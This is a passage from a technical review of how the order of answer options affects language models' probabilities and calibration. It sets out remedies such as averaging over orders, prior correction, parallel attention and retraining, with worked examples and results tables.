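| Probability in the two orders | Expected loss, single order | Expected loss, average | Cost of using one order |
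|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.698 | 0.693 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.714 | 0.693 | 0.020 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.308 | 0.693 | 1.614 |

For small effects, doubling the gap between the orders roughly quadruples the resulting loss. Someone estimating odds could ignore the effect in the top row. But reordering changes the model's favourite option in every row, so someone who only wants to know the favourite has the same problem in all of them.

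Chlon and colleagues also prove that a model with low log loss can't be very sensitive to order. If its predictions are on average within 0.01 nats of the correct distribution, the root-mean-square difference between its probabilities under two randomly drawn orders is at most about 14 percentage points.

### From reordered examples to reordered options

The experiments in this paper reorder worked examples and pieces of evidence rather than answer options. In one, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,200 MMLU questions, each tested with eight worked examples in 16 random orders. The correct answer's probability typically varied by only 1.6 percentage points between orders. Averaging the predictions across orders lowered the log loss from 0.7235 to 0.7212 and had no clear effect on accuracy. Order dependence added more to the log loss when the researchers shuffled passages of evidence for factual questions,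 at 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The formula itself also applies to options. It requires only a prediction for each order and a correct distribution that doesn't depend on the order. The marble prompts have such a distribution because they state the odds. Ordinary test questions have one too, with all the probability on the right answer. If the options have letters, the experimenter has to match each letter's probability to the option it marks before averaging.

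The loss from order dependence was small on MMLU but may be larger elsewhere. Moving an option changes its position and often its letter, and the resulting shifts in earlier experiments were often tens of percentage points. The formula also can't measure the loss from order effects in choices that have no correct distribution, such as those between portfolios.

Sometimes the order carries information that a prediction should use. Chlon and colleagues changed the position numbers inside Qwen2.5-7B so that every worked example appeared to start at the same place. On a task with unordered evidence, this reduced the variation between orders about 21-fold and raised the log loss slightly, from 0.616 to 0.636. On a task where the first example was the relevant one, the log loss rose from 0.124 to 0.660. Making a model ignore order on every task would therefore worsen predictions that should depend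 on it.

### Why the average can still be wrong

Suppose a bag holds 70% red marbles and 30% blue, and a model gives 0.90 to whichever colour comes first. Red gets 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other, which average to 0.50. The expected log loss is 1.204 nats for a randomly chosen order, 0.693 for the average, and 0.611 for the correct probabilities. Averaging removes the 0.511 nats caused by order, but leaves 0.082 because 0.50 doesn't match the actual share of red marbles.

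A single order can also have a lower loss than the averaged probabilities. If the model gave the first colour 0.75, the average would still be 0.50, but the red-first order would have a loss of 0.617. The theorem compares the average with an order chosen at random. Choosing the better order deliberately would require knowing which colour was more likely.

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) found errors that remained after averaging across option orders. The researchers showed seven open models up to 100 tosses of a biased coin and asked them to predict the next toss by choosing between lettered options. They swapped the options and combined the results to remove position bias. With more tosses, the models' probabilities generally moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 0.50 and larger ones often went too far toward 0 or 1. Position bias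 is unlikely to explain most of these errors, so the models probably also weighed the evidence badly.

Averaging probabilities over the two orders can also make a content preference look weaker than it is. In the earlier example of texts M and H, the model's log-odds leaned 2 toward M and 3 toward whichever text came first. M's probability is 0.99 when it is first and 0.27 when it is second, which averages to 0.63. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 2, or a probability of 0.88. *OSCAR* (2026), a method for ranking language models from the verdicts of model judges, corrects for this problem. In one example, a fit that left out position estimated a judge's sensitivity to quality at 0.528, and adding a term for position recovered the true value of 1.

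### Stating the odds and producing them

A model can also state the odds correctly but fail to sample according to them, as with the biased coin described earlier. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* calls this the knowledge–behaviour gap and warns that systems will go wrong if they assume a model will sample at the odds it states.

The gap is part of a broader framework that sorts calibration failures by what the model produces and what it should match.

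| Type of miscalibration | What the model produces | What it should match |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Sampled outcomes | A distribution specified in the prompt |
| Semantic | Confidence in a claim | How often such claims are correct |
| Distributional | A distribution over valid outputs | A reference distribution |
| Metacognitive | An estimate of its own competence or of an action's value | Actual success |

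Marble prompts test probabilistic calibration. Accuracy calibration is the semantic type. Sampling varied outputs requires probabilistic calibration if the prompt states the odds, and distributional calibration if it doesn't. Ranking isn't in the table because a ranking can be right even when all the probabilities are wrong.

Diagnosing a model with this framework means identifying the distribution it produces and the one it should match. Order dependence complicates this because the model produces a different distribution for each order of the options. If the prompt fixes the odds, at most one of them can be correct.

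The paper considers the objection that the four types are separate problems with separate causes. It replies that all four involve models representing their own uncertainty badly, though it presents the framework as a way to diagnose failures and doesn't claim that they share a single cause. Order effects show at least that the types need separate tests, since a model's confidence can match its accuracy across a whole set of questions while its individual answers still depend on the order of the options.

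### Accuracy calibration under different orders

Early work measured changes in models' answers, not in their confidence. In *Unveiling Selection Biases*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave six models the same questions with the options in their original order and in reverse. The models generally changed their answers more often on harder tests, though this pattern was weak or absent in the two smallest models. Google's PaLM 2 changed 7% of its answers on a test where it scored 92%, but 59% on one where it scored 31%. One of the remedies, which Wei and colleagues call "probability calibration", divides each letter's probability by how often the model chooses that letter. This is a form of prior correction and doesn't compare confidence with accuracy.

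Later studies make that comparison using the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, researchers group answers by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) measured the expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU with the options in their original order and in five random orders. The error stayed between 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points when the researchers read the probability of the letter alone, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when they read the letter together with the space before it. The choice of token therefore affected the error more than the order of the options did.

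Individual answers can change despite this stability. Hanna and Feng found that a hosted Llama-3.1-8B, probably the instruction-tuned version, changed its answer on 55% of MMLU questions when they rotated the options. The ECE can stay almost the same if reordering raises confidence on some questions and lowers it on others. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) therefore separately measures how much a confidence estimate varies when the prompt changes in irrelevant ways.

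Averaging over orders can change calibration much more than switching from one order to another. *Bits or permutations?* measured this in two small Qwen3 models on four multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Confidence, one order | Accuracy, one order | ECE, one order | Confidence, four-order average | Accuracy, four-order average | ECE, four-order average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68% | 49% | 0.182 | 58% | 55% | 0.032 |
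| Qwen3-1.7B | 91% | 67% | 0.240 | 80% | 71% | 0.084 |

Most of the improvement came from lower confidence. When the orders favour different options, no option can have a very high average probability, so the average reflects a disagreement that isn't visible in any single order. Averaging could also make a well-calibrated model underconfident, because it often raises accuracy but can't raise the mean confidence in the top answer. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to test this on, because its ECE is about half a percentage point in each order.

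The confidence a model states in words can behave differently from its next-word probabilities. Language models tend to overstate their confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) tested how stated confidence changes with option order. Qwen3-14B answered 1,502 MMLU questions, each in four orders, with five samples per order. The table groups the questions by whether the model's most frequent answer was the same in every order.

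| Questions | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same correct answer in every order | 94% | 99% |
| Answer depends on the order | 85% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer in every order | 89% | 4% |

Stability across orders is not enough to show that a confidence figure is informative. The model's stated confidence barely varied with the order because it reported about 90% for almost everything. The standard deviation was 1.8 percentage points after allowing for random variation between samples. The researchers also trained a version to state confidence based on estimates from the model's internal activity. Its expected calibration error was lower, at 0.023 compared with 0.085, but its stated confidence varied twice as much with the order.

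### Do order effects matter when a model is sure?

*Bits or permutations?* supports one reply to concerns about order, which is that it mostly affects questions on which the model is unsure. On the questions where the two leading options had the closest probabilities, about 70% of pairs of orders produced different answers in both Qwen3 models. Where the gap was largest, the figure was 0% for the smaller model and 2% for the larger one. Part of this pattern comes from how the researchers calculated the gap. They used probabilities averaged over the orders, and the average gap can be large only if the orders mostly agree.

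That detail also means the reply works only for a model that favours the same option in several orders, which a single prompt can't establish. A high probability for an option in one order doesn't show that it would get an equally high probability in another. Most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested, for example, gave nearly all the probability to one of two identical portfolios.

Changes to the model can also remove the protection. People often round each of a model's weights to a few bits to save memory. When the researchers rounded the Qwen3 models' weights to 4 bits, answers to the questions that had shown the largest gaps before rounding became much less stable. Different orders produced different answers in 51% of pairs for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one. A stability test on the original model is therefore weak evidence of how stable a compressed copy will be.

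A stable answer may still be wrong, as *One Bias Score, Two Factors* points out and the bottom row of the Qwen3-14B table shows.

A shift that looks small near certainty can also be important when estimating odds. With a content lean of 4 and a position lean of 1, an option has a probability of 0.993 when listed first and 0.953 when listed second. It is the more likely option in both orders, and its probability differs by only four percentage points. But the other option's probability rises sevenfold, from 0.7% to 4.7%, which matters to someone estimating the risk of an unlikely outcome.

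The reply also offers little reassurance about questions of opinion, where models may have no strong preference. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compared several kinds of prompt change on four models and six question sets, and reordering the options caused the most instability. Average consistency under reordering was 0.485 on questions with objective answers and 0.328 on questions about beliefs and values. Average consistency stayed above 0.92 for both types when the researchers replaced questions with logically equivalent ones.

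## Tests of remedies

The simplest remedy for order dependence is to ask the same question again with the options in another order and combine the answers. Other remedies estimate a model's bias and divide it out, change how the model processes the list, or retrain the model. Some work with any chatbot, while others need access to the model's next-word probabilities or weights. A remedy that makes answers stable can still leave many of them wrong.

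### Averaging over orders

Two options have only two orders, so averaging over both takes two calls to the model. In the invented paint example, option A has a probability of 0.80 when it comes first and 0.35 when it comes second. The mean of the unrounded probabilities is 0.578. The corresponding log-odds are 1.4 and −0.6, and their mean, 0.4, converts to a probability of 0.599. If the model's preferences for content and position add in log-odds, 0.599 is the probability that A would have without any position preference.

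The mean of the probabilities is lower because equal steps in log-odds aren't equal steps in probability. A's probability rises from 0.599 by 0.20 when A is listed first and falls by 0.24 when it is listed second. The difference between the two averages grows with the position preference, which is why it was so large for texts M and H.

Averaging log-odds requires access to the model's probabilities. An experimenter who sees only the model's text has to estimate each probability from repeated answers, and if the model never chooses an option in one order, that option's estimated log-odds in that order are minus infinity. Averaging the probabilities avoids this problem, and with equal numbers of calls in each order, the average is the option's share of all the answers.

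Longer lists have too many orders to try them all, since ten options can be arranged in more than 3.6 million ways. Using only the rotations takes one call per option, but it can leave some order dependence, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' 20-option lists.

A shortcut is to use only one order and its reversal, which takes two calls however long the list is. Wei and colleagues multiply each option's two probabilities and choose the option with the largest product. Multiplying probabilities adds their logarithms, so this picks the same option as averaging the log-probabilities. The product isn't a good estimate of a probability, though. In the paint example, the products are 0.284 for A and 0.128 for B, so rescaling would give A 0.69. Taking square roots before rescaling gives 0.599 again.

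Reversal cancels only some letter preferences. With four options, it swaps the options at A and D and those at B and C, so each option receives the average of the model's preferences for two letters. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* calculates which preferences remain. The numbers below are amounts added to the log-probabilities at A, B, C and D.

| The model's preference | Before averaging | After averaging with the reversal |
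|---|---|---|
| A steady decline from A to D | 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| For A alone | 3, −1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |
| For the outer letters | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, −1, −1, 1 |

On four-option tests, about half of a typical model's letter preference, measured by its standard deviation, remained. Averaging log-probabilities over all four rotations would cancel every preference in the table but require twice as much computation.

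### When one pass of averaging fails

In an appendix to their study of self-recognition, Davidson and colleagues explain why asking once in each order may not be enough. They suppose that a model gives each option a random score from a bell curve centred on the option's merit. The favoured place adds a bonus β to the score of whatever is there, and the model picks the higher score. If A's average score is δ above B's, the probability of choosing A is

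Φ((δ + β) / √2) when A is in the favoured place, and

Φ((δ − β) / √2) when B is,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When β is much larger than δ, these probabilities are close to 1 and 0, so their average is close to an even split.

In the log-odds version, a stronger position lean means that more calls are needed to detect a preference for one option's content. Suppose again that the lean toward A's content is 0.4 and an experimenter collects one answer in each order. The two answers name the same option 41% of the time if the position lean is 1, but only 1.4% of the time if it is 5, when nearly every pair is a tie. To show that A wins more than half of all choices, by a margin of two standard errors, the experimenter would need about 63 pairs of calls in the first case and about 1,900 in the second.

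Someone who can read the probabilities needs only two calls in either case, provided that the model's preference for a position and its preference for an answer add together. Davidson and colleagues, who worked only with text output, conclude that a single pass of averaging works only when the model's preference between the options is strong enough. It is hard to know in advance whether a particular question meets that condition. In the models they illustrate, the position preference grew stronger as the combined length of the two answers increased.

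### Prior correction

Asking every question in every rotation is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues designed a method that does this for only a small sample. They call it PriDe, for "debiasing with prior estimation". It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the questions, such as 5%, and ask each one in every rotation.
2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations and convert the averages back into probabilities that add up to one. Every option has appeared once under every letter, so the options' content contributes equally to each average. What remains is an estimate of the model's preference for each letter.
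3. Average these estimates over the sampled questions to get the prior.
4. Ask each remaining question once. Divide the probability of each letter by its prior, rescale, and choose the largest.

For the sampled questions, the answer comes from averaging over the rotations. The method doesn't need to know any correct answers.

Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.48, 0.36, 0.10 and 0.06, and its prior is 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of the others. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 1.2, 1.8, 0.5 and 0.3. After rescaling these to sum to 1, A has 0.32 and B has 0.47, so the answer changes from A to B. The prior combines the model's preferences for certain letters and certain positions, so the correction removes both together.

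With four options and a 5% sample, PriDe averages 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 1, or 1.15 calls per question. It requires next-word probabilities, which OpenAI didn't provide for gpt-3.5-turbo. Zheng and colleagues therefore estimated them from 100 answers to each prompt, which takes far more computation.

The table shows average changes, in percentage points, across 20 models on the ARC science questions, which have four options, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of common sense with five. The spread is the standard deviation of recall across the option letters.

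| Method | Calls, ARC | Spread, ARC | Accuracy, ARC | Calls, CommonsenseQA | Spread, CommonsenseQA | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rotations | 4 | −8.6 | +5.7 | 5 | −11.2 | +7.9 |
| PriDe, 5% sample | 1.15 | −5.6 | +1.3 | 1.2 | −6.9 | +1.7 |
| PriDe, 40% sample | 2.2 | −7.3 | +2.9 | 2.6 | −8.9 | +4.0 |
| Letters removed | 1 | −5.1 | −2.9 | 1 | −6.2 | −7.0 |

With a 5% sample, PriDe achieved more than 60% of the reduction in spread that using all rotations did, but less than a quarter of the gain in accuracy. Removing the letters also evened out recall but made the models less accurate. When the prompt included five worked examples, however, removing the letters raised average accuracy on both tests.

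PriDe assumes that one prior suits every question. Zheng and colleagues found that a prior from one subject worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy could fall slightly when the subjects were very different. Davidson and colleagues object that a single prior can't be enough if a model's position preference changes with the number and length of the options. An experimenter could estimate a separate prior for each kind of question, but each prior would need its own sample.

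### Fewer changed answers or a more even spread

PriDe and the reversal product can look equally effective on one measure while changing a model's answers in different ways. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* compares them using the flip rate and the positional skew, which multiply to give the overall unevenness of the letters chosen. The table covers tests with at least three options and also includes batch calibration, a simpler correction that divides each letter's probability by its average. The percentages for flips and skew are typical changes, converted from the published averages of logarithms.

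| Remedy | Flip rate | Skew | Accuracy range across letters (points) | Model pairs that change rank | Accuracy (points) | Same wrong answer in every rotation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.7 | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 0% | −32% | 9.6 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Batch calibration | −3% | −39% | 8.2 | 15.4% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Reversal product | −42% | −24% | 8.2 | 10.6% | +2.8 | +6.2 |
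| PriDe, then reversal product | −42% | −37% | 5.3 | 10.6% | +2.9 | +6.6 |

The accuracy range is the difference between a model's best and worst scores when all the right answers are at one letter. PriDe and the reversal product both cut it by roughly half. But PriDe left the flip rate almost unchanged, because about as many questions started flipping as stopped. Its main effect was to reduce the share of changing answers that were at the model's favourite letter, from 34.9% to 22.8%.

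The reversal product mainly reduced the number of answers that changed. This also made comparisons between models more reliable, since fewer pairs of models swapped ranks when the options were rotated. Applying PriDe and then the reversal product kept the lower flip rate, reduced the skew further and gave a smaller accuracy range than either remedy alone. The combination takes two calls per question, plus the calls needed to estimate the prior.

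Much of the added stability comes from the model giving the same wrong answer in every order. With the reversal product, the share of questions with the same wrong answer in every rotation rose by 6.2 points, while accuracy rose by only 2.8. The model settled on a wrong option for about two in five of the questions where its answer stopped changing. In nine out of ten of those cases, it had already chosen that option most often across the different orders. If it had been right on such a question in one rotation out of four, it would now be wrong in all four, which makes its answer more stable but lowers its accuracy.

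A method can also lower the flip rate automatically. A majority vote over a fixed set of orders returns the same answer whichever order the user started with, so its flip rate is zero even for a very poor model. The same is true of the reversal product with only two options, so the comparison leaves those tests out.

### Processing the options in parallel

Changing how the options are processed can remove the effect of order without extra calls to the model. Most tests of this approach use decision models, which return a probability for each listed option instead of predicting the next word. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compared eight remedies on one such model. It was built from Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by replacing the part that predicts the next word with one that scores the options.

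Their main measure is the accuracy drop, which is average accuracy minus the share of questions the model gets right in every order tested. The table gives averages over seven sets of questions. Computation is measured as the number of tokens processed, relative to the model without a remedy.

| Remedy | Cost | Average accuracy | Accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 67.9% | 10.4 |
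| PriDe, 5% sample | about 1 | 67.9% | 12.5 |
| Options reshuffled during training, two passes through the data | 1 | 68.6% | 9.8 |
| Average over two random orders | 2 | 68.3% | 7.0 |
| Average over eight random orders | 8 | 68.7% | 3.5 |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 14 to 32 | 68.5% | 0 |
| Options encoded separately | 1 | 60.5% | 0 |
| Options in parallel, no retraining | 1 | 66.8% | 0 |
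| Options in parallel, with retraining | 1 | 67.9% | 0 |

One remedy is to have the model encode each option separately, without the question or the other options, and then compare the results. The order of the options then can't affect the answer, but the model may miss details that depend on the question. On questions containing a negation, such as "which is not", accuracy fell from 68.0% to 44.4%.

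The parallel method, known as tree attention, lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options. All options start at the same position number, so none is first. The last token can still attend to every option. The zeros in the table follow from this design, so the useful experimental finding is that the retrained model lost no accuracy on average.

PriDe did worse here than on ordinary language models. One likely reason is that the training data spread correct answers evenly over the positions, which would leave less general position preference to remove. Liu and colleagues infer that most of the remaining order sensitivity varied from question to question. They also note that the prior was unreliable on their three smallest question sets, where PriDe did most of its harm.

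In *Rigel-Ladon*, Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026) tested Laya, a decision model that uses a different kind of network, an encoder. The released version changed its answer on 31% of 12-option questions across 24 random orders of the options. A version trained further on shuffled options changed its answer on 11%, and a version with a parallel layout never did. The additional training, as well as the shuffling, may have contributed to the drop from 31% to 11%. In a separate test, averaging over ten orders raised accuracy by at most 2.2 points, and none of the gains was statistically clear.

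Set-Based Prompting, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies parallel processing to models that predict the next word. The user marks the parts of a prompt that form an unordered set, and the model processes those parts with the same position numbers and no attention between them. This takes one call and no retraining, but it requires access to the model's attention mask and position numbers, which hosted services don't normally offer.

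In the paint passage, "one tin of green paint" and "one tin of blue paint" would become parallel branches, and swapping them wouldn't change any next-word probability. The method wouldn't make green and blue equally likely, because a preference for one word doesn't depend on order. It also wouldn't remove a preference for one letter. If each branch includes its letter, "A. green" and "B. blue" are different text from "A. blue" and "B. green", so swapping the colours between letters could still change the answer.

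### Training on the right probabilities

Extra training could correct word preferences and excessive certainty as well as order effects, but it requires access to a model's weights. Baldelli and colleagues compared two ways to train a model to return random numbers from a stated distribution. In their soft-target method, they list the valid outputs with the correct probabilities and calculate what each next token's probability should be:

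target for token v after text p = (total probability of outputs that begin with p and then v) / (total probability of outputs that begin with p)

Suppose the outputs 12, 17 and 40 should have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and each digit is a token. The target for "1" as the first digit is 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. After "1", the target for "7" is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities and these targets. The hard-target method instead draws numbers from the correct distribution and trains the model to reproduce them. This method took about ten times as many training steps.

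Both methods typically reduced the distance between the models' sampled numbers and the correct distribution by a factor of two to four, but they often reduced performance on arithmetic problems. The effect on other abilities varied. On a small collection of standard tests, soft-target training lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.463 to 0.332 but raised Qwen3-14B's from 0.682 to 0.719.

Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, used reinforcement learning instead. The model answers the same prompt many times, and each answer receives a reward of

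2 × (target probability of that answer − its share of the other answers).

Suppose a coin should land heads 70% of the time and the model answers "heads" 9 times out of 11. For each "heads", 8 of the other 10 answers are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.8), or −0.2. For each "tails", the reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0.1), or 0.4. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and then makes the better-rewarded answers more likely.

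This method needs some variety in the model's initial answers. If all 11 answers are "heads", they all have the same reward, and subtracting the average leaves zero for each. A model that almost never gives one of the valid answers would therefore learn very slowly.

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct for one to three hours on one graphics processor. For a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times too high. The training also improved the model's random draws from urns, a task close to the marble prompts, and largely preserved its general abilities. The best method they tried that required no training removed only 19% of the error.

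Training can improve a model's sampling accuracy and still increase the order effect. Suppose an option should have a probability of 0.50, and a model gives it 0.95 in one order and 0.85 in the other. After training, the model gives it 0.65 and 0.35. The average error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.15, but the difference between the orders has grown from 0.10 to 0.30. Accuracy rules out an order effect only if it is perfect in every order.

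The main results of Baldelli and colleagues and of Arabi and colleagues measure sampling accuracy, not how a model's answers change when the options are reordered. Baldelli and colleagues come closest to testing position when they ask models to write medical questions and place the right answers evenly across A to D, though this covers only where models place answers in their own questions. Most models spread the answers more evenly after training, but soft-target training made seven of the twelve write more questions in an unusable format.

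Some training methods target order directly. Buchanan and Foster penalized models for treating identical portfolios differently, and Jinquan Zheng and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to selection bias in a 2026 method, permutation-aware GRPO. In the decision-model comparison, training four times on the same data produced an accuracy drop of 14.2 points when the order stayed fixed and 9.5 points when it changed each time. Shuffling helped, but the repeated training also lowered accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of questions.

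### Changing the prompt

Prompting needs only text access to the model. Zheng and colleagues tried the simplest version on gpt-3.5-turbo, telling it that the options were in random order and asking it to consider them fairly. This did not work, and the spread of the model's recall rose slightly, from 5.5 to 6.1 points on MMLU and from 3.3 to 3.9 on ARC. In the multiple-choice and portfolio experiments, asking for reasoning had mixed effects on order dependence.

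Verbalized rejection sampling, from Xiao and colleagues' study of biased coins, gives the model the easier task of accepting or rejecting outcomes proposed by a program. The method adapts a standard statistical procedure. To get heads 70% of the time from a fair coin, the procedure accepts every head and 3/7 of the tails. Accepted heads are then 50% of all proposals and accepted tails are about 21.4%, so 70% of the accepted outcomes are heads. Each accepted outcome takes an average of 1.4 proposals, with one model call per proposal.

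Xiao and colleagues found that having the models accept or reject proposed coin flips gave substantially more accurate results than asking them for flips directly. But the model still has to accept tails about 43% of the time, and a model that always rejected tails would return only heads. The experiment measures sampling accuracy, so it can't show whether the method would reduce the effect of option order.

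Another prompt, String Seed of Thought, asks the model to write a random string and derive its answer from that. Baldelli and colleagues found that it helped when a model followed the procedure reliably, but it worked less well than their training and required more computation per sample. They also point out that when the prompt states the exact distribution, an ordinary random number generator uses less computation and has no such errors. Training and prompting are more useful for requests such as "name a random city", where nobody has listed the valid answers or their probabilities.

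### What a study should report

A study of a remedy should report the results for each order before combining them, because an average probability of 0.50 could come from 0.50 in both orders or from 0.99 in one and 0.01 in the other. With two options, the study should give the raw probability of each option in both orders. Readers can use those four numbers to work out how much the model leans toward an option's content and how much toward its position, compare the two kinds of average, and see how much probability went to words outside the list.

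For longer lists, each option should appear in each position equally often across the orders, because the formula linking flip rate and skew requires it. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* recommends reporting flip rate and skew alongside accuracy. The share of questions that get the same wrong answer in every order is also worth reporting, since it rose so much under the reversal product. For a majority vote, the flip rate is informative only when measured across the separate orders before the vote, because the vote makes it zero.

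When only text is available, a study should report how many answers it collected in each order and repeat some calls without reordering the options. Otherwise, ordinary variation between calls could be mistaken for an effect of order, as could have happened with the recent OpenAI models.
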